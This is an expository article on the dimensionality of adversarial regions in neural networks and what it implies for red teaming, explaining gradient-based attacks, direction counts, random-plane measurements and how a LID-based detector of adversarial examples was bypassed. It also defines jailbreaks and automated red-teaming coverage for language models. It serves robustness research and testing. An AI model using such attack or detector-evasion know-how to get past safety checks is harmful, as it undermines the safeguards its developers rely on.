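# The dimensionality of adversarial regions and the limits of red teaming

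## What are adversarial regions, dimension and coverage?

An adversarial region is a connected set of inputs on which a machine-learning model fails. Researchers first found these regions in image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck", and have since looked for similar ones in the language models behind chatbots. Some adversarial regions are estimated to have thousands of dimensions. People who test a model by searching for its failures can't judge from dimension alone whether a region is too large to search, because a region can have thousands of dimensions and still fill only a tiny fraction of the input space.

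### Inputs as points, errors as regions

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of h by w pixels has hw numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour picture has 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The list is a point in a space with one axis per number, and the number of axes is called the ambient dimension, D. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so D = 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072. For ImageNet, a larger collection that researchers usually feed to networks at 224 by 224 pixels, D is 150,528. The space contains every possible picture of its size, and nearly all of them look like random static.

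For each point, the classifier computes a probability for every class and outputs the class with the highest. This divides the whole space, including static, into regions that meet along borders. The error set is the set of all inputs that the classifier labels incorrectly. This definition requires a correct label, which a person can supply for a photograph but hardly for static. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a set that depends only on the network's outputs. The perceptual manifold of a class is the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above a threshold, which the paper sets at 0.9.

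An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In symbols, take a picture x with correct label y and a classifier f. The changed picture x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The change δ is a step from one point to another, ε is the longest step allowed, and the bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring length. Two norms dominate the work on images:

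- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_D²), the ordinary straight-line length of the step.
- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_D|), the largest change to any single number.

The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, which lets each number in the image change by at most eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changing all 3,072 numbers by the full amount moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, which is short compared with the roughly 22.6 that typically separates two points drawn at random from the space. The limit only approximates what a person would not notice, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) caution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no norm perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it.

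A directed search finds these errors easily, but random changes rarely produce them. A typical attack program calculates how the network's output responds to each of the D numbers, then moves them all in the harmful direction at once. Szegedy and colleagues tested both kinds of change on handwritten digits. The network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made them hardly readable. Directed changes of roughly 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. They described the errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture has trouble hitting. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that adversarial examples occupy large, contiguous regions rather than the small, scattered ones that "pockets" suggests, and sets out to measure the dimension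 of those regions.

### What dimension measures

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move while staying inside a set. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) illustrates it with a ring. A ring's intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, the angle, locates any point on it. However, a flat ring needs two dimensions to lie in, and a warped one needs three or more.

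The participation ratio is an effective dimension that reflects how evenly a set spreads over the directions of the space around it. To compute it, a researcher draws samples from the set and calculates their covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along D perpendicular directions. Then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

With three eigenvalues:

- for 1, 1, 1 the ratio is 3² / 3 = 3;
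- for 4, 1, 1 it is 6² / 18 = 2.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0.01 give 2.02, where a strict count would give 3. The flat ring has a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, so a figure for a region's dimension means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

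Both kinds of estimate tend to be too low when there are few samples. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule in which the estimate cannot exceed the number of samples. Under this rule, 1,000 samples from a set whose true ratio is 1,000 give an estimate of about 500. The nearest-neighbour method that Salvatore and colleagues use for intrinsic dimension needs exponentially more samples as the dimension grows, and they report its results as lower bounds.

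Codimension is the ambient dimension minus the dimension of the set, D − d. The lower a set's codimension, the easier the set is to hit. In three dimensions, an endless line and an endless plane nearly always meet, while two endless lines nearly always pass each other. In general, two flat subspaces nearly always meet when their dimensions add up to at least D. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) bases its measurements on this rule. If a region in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional space behaved like a flat subspace of 3,000 dimensions, its codimension would be 72, and a random slice of 72 dimensions would nearly always hit it.

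Textbook definitions of dimension are poorly suited to real regions, which are curved and bounded. The linear-algebra dimension of a set is that of the smallest flat subspace containing it, and Fort and colleagues note that an infinitesimal shift of one point can change it. Strict intrinsic dimension is the same for robust and fragile networks. A network's probabilities vary continuously with the input, so around any interior point with a probability of 0.95 there is a small ball in which the probability stays above 0.9. Inside that ball one can move in all D directions, so the perceptual manifold has intrinsic dimension D in the strict sense. When researchers measure a smaller dimension, it describes the region's shape at the scale they sampled, where the region is long in some directions and thin in the rest.

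### Full dimension, almost no volume

Suppose a model fails on exactly those CIFAR-10-sized pictures whose 3,072 values all lie between 8/255 and 247/255. The failing set is a cube with sides of 239/255, or about 0.937, centered in the unit cube of all pictures. It extends equally along every axis, so its participation ratio is 3,072 and its codimension is 0. Such a cube would fill 88% of the space in two dimensions and 0.15% in 100 dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions it fills less than one part in 10^86. Someone drawing pictures uniformly at random would almost certainly never see the model fail.

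But changing each number by at most 8/255 is enough to move any picture into the cube, so every picture that the model gets right has an adversarial example within the usual limit. The cube is a contrived case, but this kind of closeness is also common in cases that aren't contrived. This is because in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set that is not very small, a tendency called concentration of measure.

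Salvatore and colleagues reason that a high-dimensional region holds exponentially many inputs, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Such a region can still be a negligible share of the space, as the cube is. At 256 brightness levels, the cube contains more than 10^7,300 distinct pictures, but the pictures outside it outnumber them by a factor of more than 10^86. Covering numbers, which count the balls of a given radius needed to cover a set, give an exact measure of how much a region contains, but not of its share of the space.

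Neither kind of size determines the failure rate, which is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution makes the model fail. If pictures are drawn uniformly at random, the cube's failure rate is practically zero. If they all came from a camera that never records very dark or very bright values, it would be 100%. A single picture has dimension zero, but if the model got it wrong and half of all users submitted it, the failure rate would be at least 50%.

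### From pictures to prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output that its developers trained it to refuse. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the US standards agency NIST, defines it by intent, as an attack by the system's user that aims to get around restrictions on the output. The attacker starts with a request that the model should refuse and looks for a wording or context in which the model complies.

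Unlike a picture, a prompt can't be altered by a small amount. It is a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and a token can only be replaced with another token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of twenty tokens, each an isolated point. A set of isolated points has intrinsic dimension zero, so measuring the dimension of a jailbreak region requires first choosing a continuous space, such as the activations inside the model.

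The limit on the size of the change also disappears, for a reason given in *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Research on images needs a norm to keep the correct label fixed while the input changes, since turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog would change the correct label too. A model should never produce harmful output, whatever the input, so an attacker may rewrite the prompt completely and make no effort to hide the change. Success is harder to determine, because a wrong label is easy to recognize but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers usually use another language model as the judge. The attack success rate, the share of attacked requests on which an attack succeeds within its budget, is therefore affected by the judge's mistakes.

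Red teaming is a search for a model's failures by people or programs acting as attackers. The practice has roots in cybersecurity, and Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that its precise meaning for AI was still unsettled. Some teams test a model on its own, while Microsoft's testers describe emulating real-world attacks on complete products in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

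People who red-team by hand work largely by trial and error, using methods such as role play, persuasion and long conversations. Programs search by generating candidate prompts, scoring the replies and using the scores to choose the next candidates. In *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, a survey of 129 papers, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) judge that the automated methods scale well but often lack diversity. Rando and colleagues add that manual attacks still beat automated ones at finding the worst cases, whereas with images, following gradients had long outperformed people. Both judgements date from 2025 and the field is moving fast, but they have a structural cause, which is that gradients are a poor guide when the input can change only in discrete steps.

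### Three senses of coverage

Coverage is the share of possible failures that a test has checked for. One can measure it by inputs, by probability or by kinds of attack, and the three measures can differ enormously for the same test.

Coverage by inputs is the share of all failing inputs that the testers have examined. For image classifiers it is close to zero. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph can change by at most 8/255, each has up to 17 possible values, so there can be about 10^3,780 different pictures within the limit. If only one in a billion of those fooled the network, a test that found a billion failures would have examined one part in 10^3,762 of them. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures with no adversarial example inside the limit. They estimate it by running attack programs and counting the pictures for which the attacks fail. Salvatore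 and colleagues point out that this estimate is an upper bound, since a better attack may succeed.

Coverage by probability weights each case by how often it occurs under a stated distribution. Suppose users send a chatbot 1,000 failing prompts in a month, and 600 are copies of one jailbreak circulating online. A tester who examines that one prompt covers 60% of the month's failures by probability, but almost nothing by inputs.

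Coverage by kinds is the share of attack types or risk categories that testers have examined, and it is the measure that current red-teaming programs mostly report. *CART* (2026) lays out a matrix of risk categories against the model capabilities that a test exercises. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which attacks AI agents automatically, reached all 9 of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies within its first 500 successful samples. By then it had also reached more than 95 of the 108 possible pairs of category and strategy in one of its two attack settings, and more than 65 in the other. Coverage in the second setting is therefore complete if categories and strategies are counted separately, but roughly 60% if pairs are counted. Either way, coverage is measured against a list drawn up beforehand, so an attack type missing from the list does not lower the score.

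A count of successful attacks measures none of the three. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a method can score well on such a count with many variants of a single jailbreak. A score called coverage also needs careful interpretation. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), coverage reflects success in finding failures across policy categories and languages, so a high value can mean either a better attacker or a less safe model.

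Salvatore and colleagues warn that securing good behaviour over an exponentially large space of images and text may be even harder than the decade-old problem of adversarial examples. Whether a high measured dimension caps red teaming's coverage may depend on whether coverage is measured by inputs, by probability or by kinds of attack, because one kind of attack can fill a region with thousands of dimensions, and a few prompts can account for most of the failures users meet.

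## How many directions around one input lead to an error?

Researchers first measured the dimension of an adversarial region directly in 2017 and 2018, using image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. They started from one correctly classified picture and counted the independent directions in which a step of limited length produces an error. Tramèr and colleagues wanted this number to explain transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. If the errors around a picture fill many dimensions in both networks, the two sets of errors are more likely to overlap.

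"Independent" here means orthogonal, or at right angles. A space of D dimensions has at most D mutually orthogonal directions. Most of the early counts used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, so D = 784.

### From one gradient to many directions

The method starts from the loss J(x, y), the quantity that training tries to reduce. The loss is low when the network gives the correct label y a high probability. Its gradient g is a list of D slopes, one for each pixel, and for a short step r

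J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g · r.

The dot product g · r equals the length of g times the length of r times the cosine of the angle between them. This linear approximation treats the loss as having a constant slope, although the real loss is curved.

Suppose that the loss must rise by γ before the network gets the picture wrong, and that the attacker may take a step of L2 length ε. A step in the direction of a unit vector u succeeds if ε(g · u) ≥ γ. Dividing both sides by ε‖g‖ shows that the cosine of the angle between u and the gradient must be at least

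α = γ / (ε‖g‖).

The ratio above follows from the paper's definitions, but the paper prints its reciprocal and also reverses the roles of γ and ε in its informal explanation. Under the linear approximation, γ/‖g‖ is the distance m to the decision boundary along the gradient, so α = m/ε.

How many orthogonal directions can have a cosine of at least α with the gradient? Tramèr and colleagues prove that the maximum is 1/α² rounded down, or D if that is smaller. The upper bound is a form of Pythagoras's theorem. For orthogonal unit vectors u₁, …, u_k, the squared components of g along them cannot add up to more than its squared length:

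‖g‖² ≥ (g · u₁)² + … + (g · u_k)² ≥ kα²‖g‖².

Hence k ≤ 1/α². A set of k orthogonal directions reaches this bound when they are arranged symmetrically around the gradient, as the three edges at a cube's corner are around the long diagonal from that corner. Each direction then has a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient.

With α = 0.15, 1/α² is 44.4, so there are 44 directions. Each is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, at an angle of about 81 degrees. A step in any of these directions raises the loss enough only because the maximum step size is large. A step of that size along the gradient would raise the loss by almost seven times the required amount.

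Nobody knows γ in advance, so the researchers tried several values, ran the network on the resulting pictures and kept the set with the most errors. They therefore used the linear approximation only to find candidate directions, and counted the ones that fooled the network.

### What the counts were

Tramèr and colleagues set the L2 budget at 5, made adversarial examples on one network (the source), and tested them on another (the target). They used one pair of fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and one pair of convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters.

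| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Average directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Average directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the spanned space that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the spanned space that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable digits, the source network in the fully connected pair had more than 200 directions that led to an error. The convolutional networks had far fewer, and hardly any of them transferred. The often-quoted figure of about 25 dimensions for the adversarial subspace therefore counts only the directions that transferred between one pair of fully connected digit classifiers.

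The random points matter because 44 directions could each lead to an error while the model still answers correctly between them. The linear approximation predicts that mixtures of these directions also raise the loss, provided no weight is negative. If r = ε(c₁u₁ + … + c_ku_k) is such a mixture and the squares of its weights add up to 1, then the weights add up to at least 1. The mixture therefore raises the loss at least as much as the least effective single direction does. Negative weights can lower the loss because they reverse harmful directions, so the errors form something more like a cone than a full subspace.

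A budget of 5 is large for these images. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, it changes each one by about 18% of the range from black to white. Tramèr and colleagues also found that for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the boundary lay about 4 away on average along the straight path from a digit to the nearest test image of another class. A step of 5 is therefore long enough to move a typical digit much of the way toward a different digit, although the directions that the method counts do not point that way.

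In an undefended network, the average distance along an adversarial direction was 1.64. A flat boundary at that distance would allow (5/1.64)² ≈ 9 directions, far fewer than 44. The two measurements used somewhat different networks. Even on the same network, the average count over digits would probably exceed 9, because the count grows with the inverse square of the distance and the few digits closest to a boundary raise the average. Curvature of the boundary may also explain some of the gap.

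The same team ran a similar count on detectors of malicious Android apps, which take 1,000 yes-or-no features as input. Here a "direction" was a group of at most ten features to flip, and no two groups shared a feature. The team found at least one successful group for 89% of the apps and an average of 42 groups per app, of which 22 transferred. They did not check whether every altered app still worked as before.

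### The count depends on the search

Tramèr and colleagues tried two other ways of finding orthogonal directions on MNIST. One added the curvature of the loss to the approximation and found a single direction, because the best candidate perpendicular to it did not cause an error. The other used convex optimization within the region around an image where the network is exactly linear. It found 2.58 directions on average and 47 for the most vulnerable digit. The three methods therefore gave 1, 2.58 and 44.28 directions for fully connected digit classifiers. Each number is best read as a lower bound, since a search can miss directions that exist.

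The bound can be very loose. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to the L-infinity norm and applied it to 500 ImageNet photographs, stopping the search at 100 directions. For Inception v3, a standard network, 30% of the photographs had more than 50 adversarial directions. The paper also tested a version of the network that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data. For that version, at budgets of 10 or more brightness steps out of 256, about 80% of the photographs had no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient, while most of the rest had at least 90.

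Other results in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* show that the count of zero was mostly an artefact. With a budget of 16 steps, an attack that took one step along the trained network's own gradient produced an error rate of 26.6%, barely above the 22.0% on unaltered photographs. The same attack computed on a different network, Inception v4, produced 36.3%. Taking a small random step before following the network's own gradient produced 64.8%. Training had bent the loss close to each photograph so that the gradient pointed the wrong way, an effect known as gradient masking. A count that relied on the gradient therefore missed errors that were still there.

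*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimizer instead of a single linear step. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, the optimizer searches for the shortest change that causes an error, then for the shortest error-causing change orthogonal to the first, and so on, up to 50 changes. Each change must also keep every pixel within the permitted range. The 2017 MNIST experiments instead clipped pixel values afterwards, which can leave the directions no longer exactly orthogonal.

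The researchers then drew 100 random directions inside each subspace and measured the distance to the boundary. The distance grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. On the standard network, the changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, but on an adversarially trained one they became noticeable at about the twentieth. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary stays close to a photograph throughout a large subspace, contrary to the older idea that errors are isolated. However, they reported only boundary points inside the permitted pixel range. In the worst cases, these covered 40% of the sampled directions for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. They stopped at 50 dimensions because they ran out of computing power, so the experiment doesn't show where the close boundary ends.

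### Attackers who can use only some dimensions

One can also restrict the attacker to a subspace and measure how many dimensions the subspace needs for an attack to work. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues did this with classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they picked a random subspace, usually by choosing which pixel values the attack could change, and ran the attack for 16 gradient steps within it.

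The share of successful attacks turned out to depend on the budget ε and the subspace dimension d almost entirely through one quantity,

ε(d/D)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm that limits the change. For L2, p = 2 and so q = 2, which makes the exponent 1/2. For L-infinity, q = 1 and the exponent is 1.

A linear classifier is enough to derive the exponent. Its score is w · x + b, and its boundary is where the score is zero. The shortest step to the boundary that uses only the permitted coordinates has length |w · x + b| / ‖w_V‖_q, where w_V contains the weights of those coordinates. If the attacker can change only a random d of the D coordinates, the sum of the q-th powers of their weights is on average d/D of the total. Taking the q-th root gives ‖w_V‖_q ≈ (d/D)^(1/q)‖w‖_q, so the step must be about (D/d)^(1/q) times as long as it would be if the attacker could change every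 coordinate.

A CIFAR-10 image has D = 3,072 numbers. Under an L2 budget, an attacker who can change only a random 768 of them, a quarter of the dimensions, needs twice the budget to succeed as often as one who can change them all, because √(1/4) = 1/2. An attacker limited to 31 numbers, about 1%, needs ten times the budget, and one limited to a single random direction needs about 55 times. This is why random noise is a poor attack even when errors lie very close to the input. The required budget grows faster for L-infinity, where an attacker limited to 1% of the numbers would need 100 times the budget. Starting from the usual 8/255, that is more than three times the entire brightness range, so the rule must fail before that point.

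In the experiments, success dropped markedly only once the attacker had less than about 10% of the dimensions. The rule also worked less well for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the numbers. An L1 attacker on a linear classifier does best by putting the whole allowed change into the most sensitive number, and a small random subset will probably not include it. The size of the subspace therefore matters, even though the formula's exponent is zero for L1, which implies that it doesn't.

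Godfrey and colleagues stress that they measured random subspaces and that an attacker who chooses a subspace carefully can do better. On MNIST, an attack restricted to a random 44-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional input space needs an L2 perturbation about √(784/44) ≈ 4.2 times as large as an unrestricted attack does. An attack restricted to the span of the 44 directions that Tramèr and colleagues arranged around the gradient needs no increase, because that span contains the gradient.

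### Local intrinsic dimensionality and its failure as a detector

A third local measure uses neither gradients nor boundaries. It relies on the fact that the volume of a ball grows as its radius raised to the power of the dimension. If doubling the radius around a point takes the number of neighbours from 10 to 40, the data around it look two-dimensional; if it takes the number to 80, they look three-dimensional. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is the limit of this growth rate as the radius shrinks to zero. With r₁, …, r_k the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours in increasing order, the usual estimate is

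LID ≈ −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(r_i / r_k)].

The estimate is high when most neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. This happens in a high-dimensional ball because nearly all the volume lies close to the surface.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that adversarial examples should have a higher LID than normal pictures. Normal pictures lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. An attack can change every pixel, which pushes the picture off that surface to a place where its neighbours come from several surfaces. They computed LID from each network layer's activations, using 20 or 30 neighbours from a batch of 100 normal pictures, and trained a simple classifier on the results.

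The detector scored 99.24% on MNIST, 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.60% on street-number photographs against the strongest of the five attacks Ma and colleagues tried. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial picture above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. When the researchers changed the attack to keep LID low as well, it failed at least 95.7% of the time. They presented LID mainly as a way to describe adversarial regions, not as a finished defence.

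Within weeks, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got past the detector. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they ignored it and made examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. These reduced the network's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures. The paper also explains why the earlier attempt to evade LID failed. A picture's nearest neighbours change as the picture moves, so the gradient computed for the current neighbours is a poor guide to lowering LID. The gradient was similarly misleading for the search on the adversarially trained ImageNet network.

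Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested whether better training could fix the detector. They trained it on the same attack, at the same confidence setting, that it would later face. On CIFAR-10 it caught 89% of examples at the lowest setting but only 43% at a middle one. Even at the lowest setting, it caught only 43% of examples from a different attack, which favours changes to few pixels. Training on a mixture of confidence settings reduced detection of the original low-confidence attack from 89% to 45%.

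Lu and colleagues also tested examples made on another network. The CIFAR-10 detector caught between 1% and 23% of them, but most did not fool the target network. In the case with 1% detection, the network still classified 96% correctly. The MNIST results are more informative because, at the highest confidence setting of the sparser attack, the network classified only about 2% of the transferred examples correctly. The detector caught about 31% of them.

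The 2018 paper on attacking the detector raises the question of whether a high LID is a property of all adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks, and the later detection rates suggest it is a by-product. Part of the problem may be how LID is estimated. The neighbours used are all normal pictures, so the estimate describes how normal data are arranged relative to an adversarial example rather than the set of inputs on which the network fails. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) notes that work using LID as a defence often did not fully explain why it could detect adversarial examples.

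### What a local count measures

Counting directions does concern the failing set, but the result depends heavily on the budget. Imagine a network that fails on everything beyond a flat boundary 0.75 away from an MNIST digit, and ignore the limits on pixel values. Since k is (ε/0.75)² rounded down, the maximum number of orthogonal adversarial directions is:

- 1 at a budget of 0.75;
- 4 at a budget of 1.5;
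- 44 at a budget of 5;
- 784 at a budget of 21.

The region beyond the boundary is the same in all four cases. It takes up half of the unbounded space and has all 784 dimensions. The cases differ in the ratio of the budget to the distance, and under the linear approximation the count depends only on this ratio.

A network could also fail only in 44 tiny, isolated regions, each at the end of one of 44 orthogonal steps of length 5. The count would still be 44, although the regions would have almost no volume. Only samples taken between the directions can distinguish this case from a single connected region, so the 99% in the MNIST experiment is better evidence of a connected region than the 44.28 is. Those samples still lie within the perturbation budget of a single picture. To find out how far a region extends beyond that, researchers have to start from many points across the input space,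 as Fort and colleagues did for whole classes.

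## How large is the region a network assigns to one class?

Fort and colleagues measured the size of a class's region by taking random slices through input space and searching each one for an image that the network would confidently place in that class. The fewer dimensions a slice needs to contain such an image, the larger the region must be. On CIFAR-10, whose input space has 3,072 dimensions, slices of 72 dimensions or fewer were enough, implying that the regions themselves have close to 3,072 dimensions. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, used a different method and got a similar result for ordinary networks. But the first study found larger regions in more robust networks, while the second found much smaller ones.

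### Cutting input space with random planes

The random-plane method has four steps:

1. Pick a training picture X₀ that belongs to a different class from the target.
2. Pick d random directions v₁, …, v_d at right angles to one another.
3. Starting from X₀, use gradients to search for the picture X₀ + θ₁v₁ + … + θ_dv_d to which the network gives the highest probability of the target class. Only the d numbers θ₁, …, θ_d can change.
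4. Repeat this ten times for each value of d, with new pictures and directions each time.

The search usually fails when d is small and succeeds when d = D, because it can then go anywhere. Fort and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the probabilities in between and take d* to be the value of d where the curve crosses 50%. Any class with a probability above 50% is the network's answer. d* estimates the region's codimension, and D − d* its dimension, by the rule for when flat subspaces meet. If the search misses a picture that is there, d* comes out too high and the region looks smaller than it is.

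For ResNet20, a standard 20-layer network, all ten class regions had more than 3,000 dimensions. Retraining from a different random start gave consistent results. Fort and colleagues estimated the effective dimension of the photographs in one class at about 4.5.

For regions that are not flat, the method needs a broader definition of dimension. Imagine standing at X₀ and projecting the region onto a sphere around you, as stars appear on the sky. A slice through X₀ hits the region exactly when it hits this projection S. The size of the projection is its Gaussian width,

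w = average over g of the largest value of g · u for u in S,

where g is a random vector whose D entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A theorem by the mathematician Yehoram Gordon implies that a random d-dimensional slice will almost certainly miss the region if w is well below √(D − d). The effective dimension is therefore w². For a flat subspace through X₀ with n dimensions, w² is about n, as it should be.

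For other shapes, the effective dimension depends on the point from which it is measured. A solid ball in 3,072 dimensions is 3,072-dimensional by any ordinary standard. But measured from a point at distance R from its centre, a ball of radius r in D dimensions has an effective dimension of about D(r/R)². When R is twice r, that is only 768, and it exceeds 3,000 only if the ball's surface is very close to the starting picture. The CIFAR-10 result therefore reflects how large each class's region appears from a typical photograph.

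This result doesn't measure how far away the class is, because the search can travel any distance within its plane. Attackers usually have a budget that limits how far they can move an input. Under the rule that Godfrey and colleagues found for the L2 norm, an attacker confined to 72 random dimensions would need about 6.5 times the usual budget. The random planes therefore show a tester that a confident example of any class can be reached from almost anywhere, but not that one lies within an imperceptible step.

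Fort and colleagues also found that the regions grew as the training set went from 250 pictures to 50,000, and when the researchers added altered copies of the pictures. Wider networks had larger regions too. Training on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can memorize but not generalize from, made the regions smaller.

Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, were an exception to this pattern. They are usually more accurate than a single network, but their class regions were smaller. For small ensembles, the codimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. An ensemble assigns an image to a class only if most of its networks do, so its region is close to the intersection of their regions. When randomly oriented sets intersect, their codimensions add up.

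### Sampling a region from static

Salvatore and colleagues sampled images from the region a network assigns to each class. Each run starts from an image whose pixel values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The program repeatedly moves the image a step along the gradient of the target class's log-probability and brings any value outside that range back into it, until the network's confidence reaches 0.9. The final image is one sample of the perceptual manifold. The researchers drew up to a million samples per class and computed the participation ratio to measure how the samples were spread.

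| Set of pictures | Participation ratio | Ambient dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Standard network, one CIFAR-10 class | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Most robust networks, one CIFAR-10 class | about 250 | 3,072 |
| Photographs of one ImageNet class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Standard network, one ImageNet class | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

A second estimate uses only the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In a set of d dimensions, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds x with probability x^(−d). For example, the second neighbour is at least 1.5 times as far away as the first in 44% of cases when d = 2, but in under 2% when d = 10. Fitting d to the observed ratios gave about 24 for photographs and at least 150 for the most robust networks. The estimates for networks were still rising with the logarithm of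 the sample size at a million samples, but the ranking of the networks did not change as the sample grew.

The method gave similar results for CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP's region for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like static. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment, meaning that there should be exponentially many pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class but a person would not. They expect something similar in language, with many gibberish sequences leading a model to predict any given next word.

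Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of 260 for photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, while the later study reported 10. The lower number is more credible because the earlier study also found that 98 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in a class. Under the usual definition, the participation ratio could then be at most 98/0.9², or about 121. The earlier study may have used standard deviations in place of variances, which would give a higher number.

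A bigger problem with comparing people and networks is that the comparison counts every possible picture for networks but only photographs for people. A person would still recognize a dog in a 112 by 112 photograph surrounded by static that fills the rest of a 224 by 224 frame. If each number in the photograph has a variance of 0.06, and such photographs have a participation ratio of 20, then the framed pictures have a participation ratio of about 530. The human figure could therefore be far too low, but 530 is still far below 130,000. A better choice of pictures for people would narrow the gap for standard networks but not come close to closing it.

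### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use dimension to explain adversarial examples. If the "cat" region has nearly as many dimensions as the space, they argue, then every picture lies close to it, including every picture of a dog. They support this with a simple model in which the region is a solid ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in the cube of all pictures. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

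(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them the point and the ellipsoid's centre are two independent uniform draws from [0, 1], and the difference between two such draws has variance 1/6. The second term is the distance still to cover within the ellipsoid's own directions if the point lies beyond its edge.

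With D = 3,072, a region of ten dimensions lies at a squared distance of about 510. A region of 3,060 dimensions that spreads as widely as static has an R of about 16. The first term is then 2 and the second about 44, so the squared distance is about 46, roughly one-eleventh of the distance for ten dimensions.

The radius R matters as much as the dimension d, though. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions and a radius of 1 lies at a squared distance of about 468, hardly closer than the ten-dimensional region. A high-dimensional region is close to everything only if it is also wide. The participation ratio doesn't measure width, so shrinking a set to a hundredth of its size leaves the ratio unchanged.

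Salvatore and colleagues measured the squared distance from each starting picture to the point where the search entered the region. As predicted, this distance fell as the region's dimension rose, from about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension toward zero. These figures are upper bounds, since the search may not take the shortest route. To check whether starting from static affected the results, they repeated the measurement from photographs for the "truck" class in an appendix. The distances were slightly shorter than those measured from static and closely tracked them.

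For robust networks, these distances are hard to connect with actual attacks. A squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24, roughly fourteen times the 1.74 that the usual attack limit allows. Yet one of the most robust networks in the study still gets 29% of test pictures wrong under attack. An attack only has to make some wrong class more probable than the right one, which can happen well below 90% confidence. Nearby high-confidence regions therefore don't explain the remaining errors of robust networks.

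### How much of the dimension comes from the static?

Uniform static varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio is D. A finite sample of it scores a little less. By the rule that Chun and colleagues derived for sample size, a million pictures of pure static would score

1 / (1/1,000,000 + 1/3,072) ≈ 3,063

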